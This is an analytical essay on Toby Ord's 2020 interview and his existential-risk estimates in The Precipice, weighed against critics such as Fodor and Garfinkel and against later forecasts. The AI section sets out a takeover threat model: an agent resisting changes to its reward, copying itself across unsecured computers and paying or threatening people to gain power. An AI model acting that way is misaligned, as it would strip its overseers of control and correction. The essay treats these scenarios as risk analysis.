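# Toby Ord's 2020 Future of Life Institute interview on The Precipice and the ranking of existential risks

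## The interview of spring 2020 and how Ord compared the risks

Toby Ord is an Australian moral philosopher who in 2020 was a senior research fellow at the University of Oxford. He founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and helped start effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. His book *The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* came out in Britain on 5 March 2020 and in the United States on 24 March, as Covid-19 spread through both countries. It surveys the events that could permanently end humanity's prospects, from asteroids to engineered diseases, and gives a rough probability for each. Ord puts the total risk over the next hundred years at one in six. He puts the largest single risk, at one in ten, as unaligned AI, meaning artificial intelligence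 whose goals differ from those of the people it should serve.

Ord gave two long podcast interviews about the book that spring. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) lasts more than three hours and appeared on 7 March from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on using their careers to do good. *The Precipice* (2020), hosted by Lucas Perry, lasts about seventy minutes and appeared on 1 April from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Perry spent most of the episode on why the long-term future matters and about twelve minutes on the risks themselves. Ord's best-known number, one in ten for AI, never comes up. Much of the reasoning behind his numbers therefore has to come from the book or the 80,000 Hours interview.

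### What counts as an existential catastrophe

When Perry asked for a one-sentence definition, Ord called an existential catastrophe "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential" and defined an existential risk as the risk of such a catastrophe. He uses "potential" to mean the range of futures that humanity could still bring about. Extinction reduces that range to a single future in which humans make no more choices. An unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or a bad political or economic order that becomes permanent, leaves only a few meagre options.

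This definition is much stricter than "very large disaster". The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe, and perhaps one in ten worldwide, but it posed no existential risk in Ord's sense because civilisation carried on. A permanent tyranny, however, could qualify without killing everyone. Ord also told Wiblin that the catastrophe happens when humanity passes the point of no return, which for a slow process like climate change might come long before the worst of the deaths.

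Ord gave Perry several reasons to care about existential risk and said that any one of them was enough. An existential catastrophe would almost certainly be terrible for the people alive at the time, and it would cut off a future that might last millions of years or more. It would also break the chain by which each generation has inherited tools and knowledge from the ones before. He was unenthusiastic about the older style of argument, which multiplies a tiny chance of extinction by an astronomical number of future people, because it had always struck him as a bit like a trick.

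Ord calls the present period the Precipice. It began in the twentieth century, when nuclear weapons first enabled humanity to destroy its own future. He thinks it can last only a few centuries, because a species that keeps running risks this large soon either fails or learns to reduce them. Following the astronomer Carl Sagan, he attributes the danger to technological power having grown exponentially while wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". Wisdom here means humanity's ability as a group to be patient, prudent and coordinated. A typical species lasts about a million years and *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who is strong enough to get into serious trouble but barely thinks past the end of the day.

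Ord's example for Perry was a Soviet submarine during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American ships, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo, dropped practice depth charges to force it to surface. The captain ordered the torpedo fired and the political officer agreed, which would have been enough on the flotilla's other submarines. But the flotilla commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and persuaded the captain not to fire. Ord thinks that firing the torpedo would probably have led to a full-scale nuclear war, but that humanity would probably have survived it.

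### Why a long survival record limits natural risk

Ord's case for treating natural risk as small does not depend on knowing what all the natural risks are. *Homo sapiens* has been around for about 2,000 centuries, and through all of them asteroids, volcanoes, exploding stars and any hazards that nobody has discovered yet have had their chance to wipe the species out. Suppose the chance of extinction in one century is $r$, and that it stays the same over time. The chance of getting through 2,000 centuries in a row is then

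$$(1-r)^{2000}.$$

If $r$ is 1%, this comes to about 2 in a billion. If $r$ is 0.1%, the chance of surviving is about 14%, and if $r$ is 1 in 10,000, it is about 82%. So the record is very strong evidence against a risk of 1% per century and moderate evidence against 0.1%. It is nearly useless for telling 1 in 10,000 apart from 1 in a million, since survival is likely under both.

This also explains why Ord quotes slightly different limits, under 1 in 1,000 to Perry and under 1 in 2,000 to Wiblin. The limit is not sharp, because it depends on how much luck one is willing to assume.

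Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, did the calculation properly, by the year. They assumed a constant extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving $t$ years is $e^{-\mu t}$, and asked which rates make 200,000 years of survival too improbable. Rates above 1 in 14,000 per year fail even a very lenient test (a relative likelihood of one in a million), and rates above 1 in 87,000 fail a more ordinary one (one in ten). Per century, these limits are roughly 1 in 140 and 1 in 870, and the figure Ord gave Perry corresponds to the second. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the second limit to about 1 in 8,700 per century, but this treats the whole genus as a single survivor even though most of its species died out.

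This reasoning may be biased because only surviving species can do it. If thousands of planets had human-like species and most of them died out, the survivors would all look back on an unbroken record and conclude that they were safe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this and found that if extinction were common, most of the few species that lasted long enough to do science would have got there unusually fast, and so would see a short history behind them. In their simplest model, correcting for the bias loosens the limits on extinction risk by at most a factor of two. Their argument fails if species always need a fixed time, close to 200,000 years, to develop science, but the researchers consider this implausible. Ord was a bit more guarded with Wiblin, and granted that some theories of anthropics (the study of how to reason from the fact of one's own existence) would cause problems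 for parts of the book.

This gives only an upper limit on natural risk. Ord's best estimate of the total, which he gave to both interviewers, is 1 in 10,000 per century, a tenth of the limit he gave Perry. He supports it by going through the known hazards. Astronomers believe they have found every near-Earth asteroid wider than ten kilometres and about 95% of those between one and ten, and none of the known ones will hit within a century. He puts the risk from exploding stars at one in a billion. Supervolcanoes, which geologists understand much less well, account for nearly all of the total risk. The chance of such an eruption in a given century is about 1 in 200, so humanity has probably lived through around ten. Combined with Ord's 1 in 10,000, that rate implies that such an eruption would have about a 2% chance of ending humanity's potential.

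The survival argument works only if the risk has stayed constant, or at least has not trended upward. Nuclear weapons had existed for 75 years in 2020, so there was not even one full century of survival to count. Ord made a similar calculation about civilisation for Wiblin. Some fifty centuries of cities and writing support an upper limit no tighter than about 2% per century, and the two centuries since the industrial revolution support one of about 50%, which is too high to be reassuring. The argument does not cover even ordinary pandemics. Ord pointed out to Perry that the new coronavirus had reached people through human activity and then crossed continents by aeroplane, so 2,000 centuries without air travel are a poor guide to it. He therefore classes "natural" pandemics as anthropogenic risk, the risk that human activity creates.

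As Ord told Wiblin, none of this shows that anthropogenic risks are high. It only removes a general reason for thinking they are low, so each risk needs its own argument.

### The table of estimates

Ord collected his estimates in Table 6.1 of the book, and Wiblin read most of it on air. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post by the forum user MichaelA, gives the figures for other environmental damage and for "other" and "unforeseen" anthropogenic risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites the book for the total natural risk. All the figures are for the chance of existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

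| Risk | Ord's estimate in the book | Does Ord say the figure in Perry's episode? |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | No |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Yes |
| **Total natural risk** | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
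| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | No |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | No |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | No |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | No |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | No |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | 1 in 6 | No |
| **Total existential risk** | 1 in 6 | Yes |

The "other" row includes permanent dystopias, nanotechnology and radical scientific experiments. If one treats the rows as independent, they combine to about 18%, which is close to one in six given the rounding. AI alone accounts for roughly half of that total, and the four rows for which Ord gives more than 1 in 1,000 account for almost all of it. He doesn't give a number for any of those four in Perry's episode.

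Ord told Wiblin that these are his own subjective estimates and that people can read the book without coming to share them. He published them because words like "serious" or "severe" could mean one in a million to one reader and one in ten to another. The table's caption adds that any entry could easily be three times too high or too low. In a post, MichaelA calls even that surprisingly confident for such a subject and suggests that the estimates could be off by a factor of ten or fifty. If the caption is right, the risk from AI could be anywhere from 1 in 30 to 3 in 10, and the risk from engineered pandemics anywhere from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. These ranges overlap, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The risk from nuclear war, at no more than 3 in 1,000, stays well below both.

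Ord's guess of one in six for the total risk also includes some optimism, because it accounts for what he expects humanity to do to protect itself. He told Wiblin the figure would be more like one in three if the world carried on mostly ignoring the problem. He told Perry that people could have a 99% chance of getting through the century if they made the right choices.

### Nuclear war and climate change

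Ord explained to Wiblin that his estimate for nuclear war is the product of two guesses. He gives a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war within the century and a 2% chance that such a war would end human potential, which makes the combined risk 1 in 1,000.

The main danger is nuclear winter. Soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, too high for rain to wash it out, and cools the planet for a decade or more. Frosts shorten the growing season and harvests fail, which could starve enormous numbers of people. But Ord was struck that the scientists now working on nuclear winter, whom one would most expect to take an extreme view, do not suggest it would cause extinction. New Zealand, with its mild coastal climate and its fisheries, would probably keep an industrial society going.

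The estimate is 2%, rather than far smaller, mostly because the models may have missed something. Nuclear weapons had existed for nearly four decades before anyone proposed nuclear winter, and they could have other harmful effects that no one has discovered yet. A future arms race might also produce far more weapons than the Cold War did.

Ord gave climate change the same estimate as nuclear war, though he had expected to find nuclear war riskier than he did. He had also expected to show fairly easily that climate change poses little existential risk, but this proved harder than he thought. A runaway greenhouse effect that boils away the oceans seems impossible on the best evidence, but scientists are less sure they can rule out a milder version that could still add 40°C. Permafrost and methane-bearing ice on the sea floor each hold more carbon than humanity has ever emitted. Nobody expects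 them to release it all quickly, but scientists can't quite rule it out. Ordinary warming is also uncertain. In 2020 the standard range for a doubling of carbon dioxide was 1.5 to 4.5°C, and scientists gave only two-to-one odds that the true figure lay within it.

Ord could not find a mechanism by which climate change would cause an existential catastrophe. Even at 10 or 20°C of warming, substantial parts of the world would remain habitable, and he reminded Perry that civilisation has arisen independently about five times. His estimate of 1 in 1,000 comes mainly from the possibility that such a large and rapid change might have an effect nobody has modelled. He reasons similarly about other environmental damage. The particular disasters people propose, such as the loss of pollinating insects, do not seem capable of causing an existential catastrophe, but the combined strain might be.

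A probability like that is hard to use because it covers whatever climate models leave out, so no model can confirm or refute it. A reader could estimate 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 without contradicting any of the evidence Ord cites. In the post, MichaelA singles out the estimate for other environmental damage as suspiciously high, at ten times the figure for natural pandemics, but admits to having no real argument against it.

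The table also understates the importance of war, which makes other catastrophes more likely. Ord calls anything that does this a "risk factor", whether or not it could destroy humanity's potential by itself. Talking to Wiblin, he guessed that removing all chance of war between great powers would cut total existential risk by about a tenth, because countries that trusted each other would build fewer weapons and handle every other danger better. That cut is more than one percentage point, over ten times the risk the table gives for nuclear war. He put the indirect contribution of climate change between 0.1% and 1%.

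### Engineered pandemics

Ord rates the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and the risk from natural ones at 1 in 10,000, more than three hundred times lower. His main reason is that a person can design a weapon specifically to kill, while evolution favours germs that spread, and killing the host usually hinders their spread.

Laboratory accidents were the first thing Ord raised with Perry. Some researchers deliberately make viruses more transmissible or more deadly to learn what to watch for in nature, and germs have escaped even from the highest-security laboratories. He thinks this work is reckless. But he told Wiblin that it accounts for little of the 1 in 30 estimate, because the altered strains are still fairly close to wild ones and would be unlikely to kill everybody.

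State weapons programmes worry Ord more. The Soviet Union reportedly made smallpox by the ton, and accidental releases from its programme killed its own citizens. It continued the programme for years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The convention's entire budget is smaller than that of a typical McDonald's restaurant.

The spread of the technology adds to the risk. Ord told Perry that university students had reproduced two major breakthroughs in genetic engineering within two years of their discovery. As techniques get easier, the number of people able to misuse them grows from a handful to thousands and perhaps millions. That pool may eventually include someone like the members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and hoped to destroy the world. Such groups are weak now, but Ord guesses that they contribute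 more of the risk over the whole century than governments do.

These are good reasons for putting engineered pandemics far above natural ones, but they do not establish the figure of 1 in 30, and neither interview contains a breakdown like the 5% and 2% for nuclear war. This is partly because Ord withheld material. When Wiblin asked how much he had held back about the worst possibilities, he answered, "Quite a lot." Publishing the details could help someone carry them out. Ord also said, reasonably, that people should not simply trust anyone who claims to have heard frightening things. But without the details, outsiders have very little against which to check one of the largest numbers in the table.

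### The question about AI

Perry listed the main anthropogenic risks, then asked Ord to say a little about each and to explain "why you view unaligned artificial intelligence as the biggest risk". Ord began with the existing risks of nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. He then said that technologies still on the horizon scared him most, and named engineered pandemics and unaligned AI as his chief concerns. He did not rank one above the other, and he had not yet said why AI would be dangerous.

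Perry then said that listeners would already know many of the arguments about AI, "so I think that we could skip some of the crucial considerations there", and asked instead about engineered pandemics, including Ord's estimate of the risk. Ord gave the reasons above but no figure. He mentioned AI once more, in passing, when he gave alignment research as an example of protective work.

The description of AI as the biggest risk in this episode is therefore Perry's, though it matches the book. Wiblin also kept the topic short because 80,000 Hours had already covered it so often, but he asked why the figure was so high. Ord built the one in ten estimate from the chance that machines overtake human intelligence this century and the chance that people then lose control of their future.

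## Why Ord put unaligned AI first, and the case against his figure

In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord gave about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century. If they do, he thinks there is an 80% chance that humanity comes through the change still in charge of its future, and so a 20% chance that it doesn't. Multiplying the two gives his estimate:

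$$0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1.$$

Ord said the 50% reflects what he knows of the field (his first degree was in computer science) and matches surveys in which both AI experts and the public put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) this century at about half. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. The book shows how much these survey answers vary with the question. Researchers gave even odds that by 2061 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group, asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave 2138. Ord's hundred years end between those two dates, so 50% is a fair summary of the surveys, though their results are very unstable.

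The 20% figure has less support. Ord bases it mainly on the views of people working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), who find the problem extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. But people tend to go into alignment research because they already think the problem is hard, so their pessimism partly reflects who chose the field. Ord also asked why anyone would be much more than 80% confident of keeping control of a technology that nobody had built yet. That is a reasonable challenge to a confident optimist, but it gives little reason to choose 20% over 5%.

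Ord disputes one reason for optimism, that nobody would finish building a machine they expected to ruin them. He points to nuclear weapons, where some of the people deciding whether to renew their arsenals counted mutual destruction as a point in favour. He also expects the arguments about AI to stay uncertain, so some developers will put the danger at 50% and others at 2%, and those who believe 2% will go ahead.

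### How an AI could take control without robots

The book's argument starts with reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, giving it a numerical reward for good results. In 2020, one of the leading ideas for building AGI was to combine this with deep learning (large neural networks that learn from data). But Ord argues that nobody knows how to put human values into the reward.

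Suppose a very capable agent has a slightly wrong reward, and its makers notice and try to change the reward. The agent has a reason to resist, because after the change it would pursue something else and do worse by its current goal. It also has a reason to gather computing power and human helpers, because these are useful for almost any goal. Ord complains that researchers can't yet build a system that responds to such a mismatch by adopting its makers' values instead of working around them.

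An agent with these incentives would still need a way to get power. Ord told Wiblin that many people struggle to see how it could because they picture robots. Hitler and Stalin each started as one person and came to control a large part of the world's military power by getting others to act for them. An AI on the internet could copy itself onto millions of unsecured computers, then pay, threaten or entice people to do its physical work. In one scenario in the book, the system builds up a large criminal underworld until it has the power of a nation state.

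"I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk," Ord said. Even an AI that went badly wrong might keep people around, because humans may be the most interesting thing in the part of the universe it can reach. This would still be an existential catastrophe, because people would exist to serve the AI's goals and would no longer choose their own future.

The book concentrates on an AI seizing control because Ord finds that scenario the most plausible. It also mentions people gradually handing over more and more power to AI, and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. As MichaelA points out in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord never explains whether his one in ten figure includes these scenarios. If it doesn't, his estimate of the total risk from AI is higher than the table suggests.

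### Starting from a very low probability

Ord disagrees with the many people who think a claim this large should start with a probability near zero and rise only with evidence. He thinks that rule is useful in scientific debate, where it guards against false positives, but is a poor way to form beliefs. He told Wiblin that he uses ordinary Bayesian reasoning, starting with a sensible probability (a "prior") and adjusting it as evidence comes in. If the typical AI researcher gives even odds on AI that outthinks humanity, Ord sees no reason to assume that people will stay in control. He would start the probability that they don't somewhere between 5% and 95%. Multiplying that range by his 50% chance of such AI gives 2.5% to 47.5%, so the prior alone doesn't establish a figure of one in ten.

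Wiblin's co-host, Arden Koehler, worried that this reasoning would make people fear everything they know nothing about. Ord agreed that there has to be some positive reason for concern. For AI, he drew an analogy with humanity's rise over other animals and argued that a goal-directed agent has reasons to deceive people and take control. Without these arguments, he would be a lot less concerned. He would also worry less if advanced AI turned out to be a system that only answers questions and can't readily be made into an agent.

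The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped Ord start effective altruism, had a much lower prior and put the total existential risk this century under 1%. If humanity might last a million centuries, the chance that this one is the most important looks like one in a million before any evidence is considered. Ord objects to spreading the probability evenly across all those centuries. He thinks it should decline over time, which gives the early centuries a larger share.

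Ord also conceded that his 10% estimate is an average over a broad range of possible values, and that large estimates for poorly understood risks like this one could change the most with the least new evidence.

### Fodor's estimate of 1 in 2,000

James Fodor, a critic from within effective altruism, published a much lower estimate in 2020. He split the AI risk into four steps:

1. Someone develops AGI within the century (50%).
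2. The AI gains enough power to dominate humanity (10%).
3. It has a reason to do so (10%).
4. It causes extinction, or keeps control permanently and greatly reduces humanity's potential (10%).

$$0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0005$$

Fodor's estimate is 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's. He warned readers not to take his numbers very seriously and offered them mainly to show how far he disagreed. He accepts Ord's 50% for the first step, so they disagree only about what happens after AGI arrives. Ord puts the chance of disaster then at 20%, and Fodor puts it at 0.1%.

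On power, Fodor argues that people don't gain control over others through intelligence. Hitler and Stalin were capable men but far from the greatest minds of their generation, and they took over existing institutions. A program with no body would struggle to inspire the loyalty and fear they relied on. On motive, he says Ord assumes an agent that maximises its reward, but people often settle for "good enough" or act from habit, and an AI might too. On permanence, he says a superintelligent agent could change its goals, so a bad period under AI rule need not last forever.

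The first argument is weaker than it looks, because Ord had included communication and teamwork in what he called "something broadly like our intelligence". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who replied to Fodor, added that an AI could deal with people through a laptop screen, as people were doing during the pandemic. The point about motive is stronger, and Shah accepted it as a criticism of how Ord had put the argument.

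A bigger problem with the arithmetic is that Fodor treats the steps as roughly independent, though they share causes. An AI with both the power and the motive to take over would usually have the motive to stay in charge. Shah put the last step at 99%, which alone raises Fodor's total tenfold, to 0.5%.

Uncertainty about what advanced AI will be like also makes the steps correlated. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is a dangerous kind, for which each of the last three steps is 80% likely, and a 90% chance that it is a harmless kind, for which each is 2% likely. Each step on its own is still about 10% likely, as in Fodor's list. But the chance of all three happening is about 5%, compared with Fodor's 0.1%, which raises the final answer from 0.05% to about 2.6%.

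The estimate also depends on how one divides the path into steps. Shah's own numbers came to about 1% when he imagined a single AI taking over and about 8% when he imagined many AI systems acting together. Long chains of steps tend to produce small numbers, but Ord's two-step version puts everything difficult into one factor that he barely breaks down. Fodor complained, fairly, that a book of more than 400 pages never explains how Ord reached his estimates.

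Fodor also doubted that deep learning could lead to AGI without major new ideas. He thought it was too specialised to generalise well and had no human-like understanding, and that success at Atari games proved little because those games supply a clear score. Most of this was out of date by 2026. Language models handle a huge range of tasks, many of which have no score. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Fodor had also expected researchers to simulate a human brain before building general AI by other means, which now looks very unlikely. Two of his observations have held up better: networks need enormous amounts of data, and people can still fool them with carefully chosen inputs.

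All this has a limited effect on Fodor's total. Even if AGI were certain, his figure would only double, to 0.1%, while Ord's would double to 20%. The later steps matter more, and opinion has moved on those as well. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls arguing in January 2025 that an AI could not want to kill people unless it had wants, which is close to Fodor's third step. He now says his earlier objections have well-known answers, though he is still too uncertain to argue for any particular position.

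Fodor's estimate for engineered pandemics is far lower again, and he reaches it in five steps. He gives 1% that a germ capable of causing extinction is biologically possible, 10% that making one becomes feasible this century, 20% that somebody produces and releases it, 10% that public health measures fail in all major nations, and 10% that medicine fails too. The product is 2 in a million, less than one ten-thousandth of Ord's 1 in 30.

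He is right that a germ would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people to leave fewer than 7,000 alive, and that its makers could hardly test it without attracting attention. But he counts only extinction, while Ord also counts a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The last two steps are also linked, since a germ might defeat quarantine by spreading too fast for vaccine makers to keep up.

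Fodor still ranks AI above engineered pandemics. He estimates that it is 250 times more dangerous, compared with three times in Ord's estimates.

### Garfinkel's doubts about the classic arguments

Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was sympathetic to work on AI risk but thought the published arguments needed much more scrutiny. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) presents his case at length. He mainly criticises Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, but several of his points also apply to Ord.

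Garfinkel expects more gradual progress than in the classic stories, where a single system often leaps far ahead of everything else. He expects weaker systems to fail in smaller ways first, and developers to see the problem coming. He admits that seeing a problem coming doesn't guarantee solving it, and gives climate change as the example.

Garfinkel also distrusts thought experiments in which an AI takes an instruction literally and turns the world into paperclips. Developers would train a real system on examples of people responding sensibly to requests, or on people's reactions to what it did. Either method rewards common sense. Researchers can train a machine to recognise faces without being able to write down what a face is, so they may not need to write down human values either. This weakens the book's claim about rewards, and language models have so far mostly interpreted ordinary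 requests sensibly, which fits Garfinkel's view.

His best-known objection is to the argument that most possible goals would lead a powerful AI to do terrible things. He points out that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, yet engineers close them all. The danger from AI likewise depends on whether the process of building it steers towards safe designs.

These objections don't rule out the possibility that a system could behave well throughout its training while learning a goal that differs from the intended one. The difference might show only in new circumstances. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans invented contraception. Garfinkel discussed this idea but said that he didn't properly understand it and that nobody had yet worked it out in much detail. His criticism therefore shows that the arguments of 2020 were incomplete,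 but it doesn't show that AI is safe.

He later put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at 0.1% to 1%. Ord's AI estimate was the only one he meaningfully disagreed with, although he would probably have lowered the estimates for other human-caused risks too. He still thought AI was among the best things to work on.

### Whether 2% and 10% call for the same action

Ord told Wiblin that someone who put the AI risk at 2% would not be far from his own view, because in such an uncertain area a little evidence can move an estimate by a factor of five. He added that the right actions are "not that different" under the two estimates.

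This is true of the decision to take AI seriously at all, since a 2% chance of losing humanity's whole future would still be twenty times Ord's estimate for nuclear war. But it is not true of the ranking, because at 2% AI falls below engineered pandemics, which he puts at 1 in 30, and below his catch-all for unforeseen risks. Given his 50% for AGI, AI stays in first place only if the chance of losing control afterwards is above about 7%. Ord puts that chance at 20%, but nothing in the interview rules out 5%.

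A simple model that Ord discussed in the same interview gives a rough size for the difference. Suppose every century carries the same total risk $R$, so that humanity lasts $1/R$ centuries on average. If AI accounts for $a$ of this century's risk, removing that part adds roughly $a/R$ centuries to the expected future. On Ord's estimates, $R$ is about 18% and $a$ is 10%, so the gain is 0.56 centuries. If $a$ is 2% instead, $R$ drops to about 10.5% and the gain to 0.19 centuries. Work on AI would then be worth about a third as much, which could easily change where the next million pounds should go. Ord writes in the book that the variation between risks makes it "extremely important to prioritise our efforts on the right risks".

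### What other forecasters have said

Almost nobody else has asked exactly Ord's question, so the wording of each question matters as much as the numbers. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which compared experts with superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events), asked about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in the post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked about extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety answered a question closer to Ord's. The newest forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed a standing panel in May and June.

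| Who | Outcome from AI, unless stated | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe, with or without extinction | Within 100 years | 10% |
| Fodor, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Within 100 years | 0.05% |
| Garfinkel, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Within 100 years | 0.1–1% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
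| Tournament experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | No date | About 5% |
| Meeting attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% |
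| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 10% |

The tournament's 12% is for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, whereas Ord's figure is for the loss of humanity's long-term potential, so the 12% doesn't directly support his estimate. A disaster on that scale would probably leave this potential intact, while an AI that took control and kept people alive would not count toward the 12% at all. The choice of outcome can change the estimates enormously. For biological risks, the superforecasters' median was 1.8% for a catastrophe on this scale and only 0.01% for extinction. They also put nuclear war above AI, at 4%, which makes sense for a question about mass death and doesn't contradict Ord's order.

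In a later exercise, 22 participants did estimate the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The worried group, all experts in the field, gave 20%. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave 0.12%, so the gap was nearly as wide as the one between Ord and Fodor. The definition, which included outcomes such as a population that stays below one million for a million years, was still narrower than Ord's. One reader, who expected AI takeover to leave the economy growing and some people alive, thought the definition captured only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes he had in mind.

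The 25% figure from the 2026 meeting is for a question much closer to Ord's, but that question covered every cause, not only AI. The organisers had also invited people who already worked on these risks.

The Forecasting Research Institute defined rapid progress as AI that can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The institute's 10% figure is best compared with Ord's 20%, because both are conditional on such AI arriving. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, but about 30% if it is slow. So whether these experts would rank AI first may depend on how fast it improves.

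Some researchers inside the AI companies now give figures like Ord's for a worse outcome, human extinction. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" above 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of alignment research, gave no number but warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). His wording is the closest of the three to Ord's idea of catastrophe.

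Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like 10% sounds scientific but isn't based on data. She is right that there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, but this is as much a problem for Fodor's 0.05% as for Ord's 10%.

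## What Ord advised about causes and careers in 2020

In the Future of Life Institute episode, Ord explained his cause by comparing it with two others that effective altruists support, helping poor people in distant countries and helping animals. Longtermists, who see improving the long-term future as a key moral priority, try to help people in distant times. All three groups have to show that their help can reach anyone. This is awkward for longtermists because people have been growing richer and more powerful for centuries, so those alive in 2300 might be better placed than anyone today to solve their own problems.

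Ord answers that nobody can undo an existential catastrophe. If humanity dies out this century, nobody will be left to repair anything, and if a tyranny becomes permanent, later generations will have to live under it. By contrast, future people may well be able to repair a damaged economy or rewrite bad laws. The argument therefore supports a narrower claim than "help the future", because it gives people today a special responsibility only for losses that would be permanent and could happen soon.

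Economists usually give future benefits less weight. Ord accepts most of this, because money is worth more to someone who gets it earlier. He objects only to "pure time preference", which gives a person's welfare less weight simply because it comes later. At a rate of 1% a year, a man would matter about 2% more than a brother two years younger with an equally long and happy life. Over long periods the effect is enormous. Since

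$$1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000,$$

a disaster 10,000 years from now would count about 21,000 times as much as the same disaster 11,000 years from now. Ord doubts that anyone has this intuition. He thinks people neglect the distant future because they seldom consider that their actions could affect it permanently. Environmentalism persuades him that they do care once someone points this out.

### Reasons that don't depend on the far future

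Ord told Perry that the long-term future moves him most, but he wanted a case that would also persuade people who don't care about it. The most obvious part of that case is the harm to people alive when a catastrophe happens. If the risk is one in six within a century, those people could include today's children.

Ord's argument about inherited tools and knowledge draws on the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between generations. Ord argued that people can do nothing for the dead in return, so they can honour what they received only by doing the same for those who come next. He called the living "the trustees of this vast inheritance" and said that the first of 10,000 generations to lose it would be the worst of them all.

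Ord also mentioned an argument he associates with Carl Sagan and the physicists Martin Rees and Max Tegmark. Earth may be the only place in the universe with life, or at least intelligence, in which case human extinction would remove something that exists nowhere else. Other species also have a stake in human survival, because the brightening sun will make Earth uninhabitable for them in about a billion years and only humanity could delay that.

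Any one of these arguments may give someone a reason to care about existential risk without giving them a reason to put it ahead of global poverty. For someone who counts only the people alive now, a disaster that kills everyone is barely worse than one that kills 99%. The argument from rarity depends on a fact that nobody knows. To rank existential risk above other causes, someone probably has to give some weight to the size of the future, and also think that the risk is large enough and that people can reduce it.

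Ord distrusts the older argument from tiny chances because of that second condition. Suppose the future could hold $10^{30}$ people. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion billion would then save a trillion lives on average, about ten times the number of people who have ever lived. This would outweigh almost any other use of money, even though nobody could check the probability. Ord compared the argument to a proof that zero equals one, where a listener can't find the faulty step but still doesn't believe the conclusion. He added that people from the humanities are alarmed that anyone would make moral decisions this way.

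Ord's own argument uses much larger chances, such as 1 in 6 and 1 in 30. A milder form of the problem still applies to individuals, because one researcher among hundreds can expect to change even a large risk only slightly.

### Policy advice

Ord's overall goal is existential security, his term for a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. He told Perry that reaching it requires more than dealing with each danger as it appears. New technologies create risks that nobody includes in their price, which he called a "shadow cost", and he wants developers to treat reducing those risks as part of the cost of doing business. He thinks harder questions, such as what the best possible future would be, can wait until humanity is safe.

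He also wanted people to move in both directions between science and government. Technical people often complain that officials don't understand the internet, but they rarely go into government themselves, and Ord thought some of them should. He wanted more scientists to work on how to govern their own technologies. On biological weapons, he wanted countries to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention and have it carry out inspections. In 2020 the convention had four employees, according to Wiblin and colleagues.

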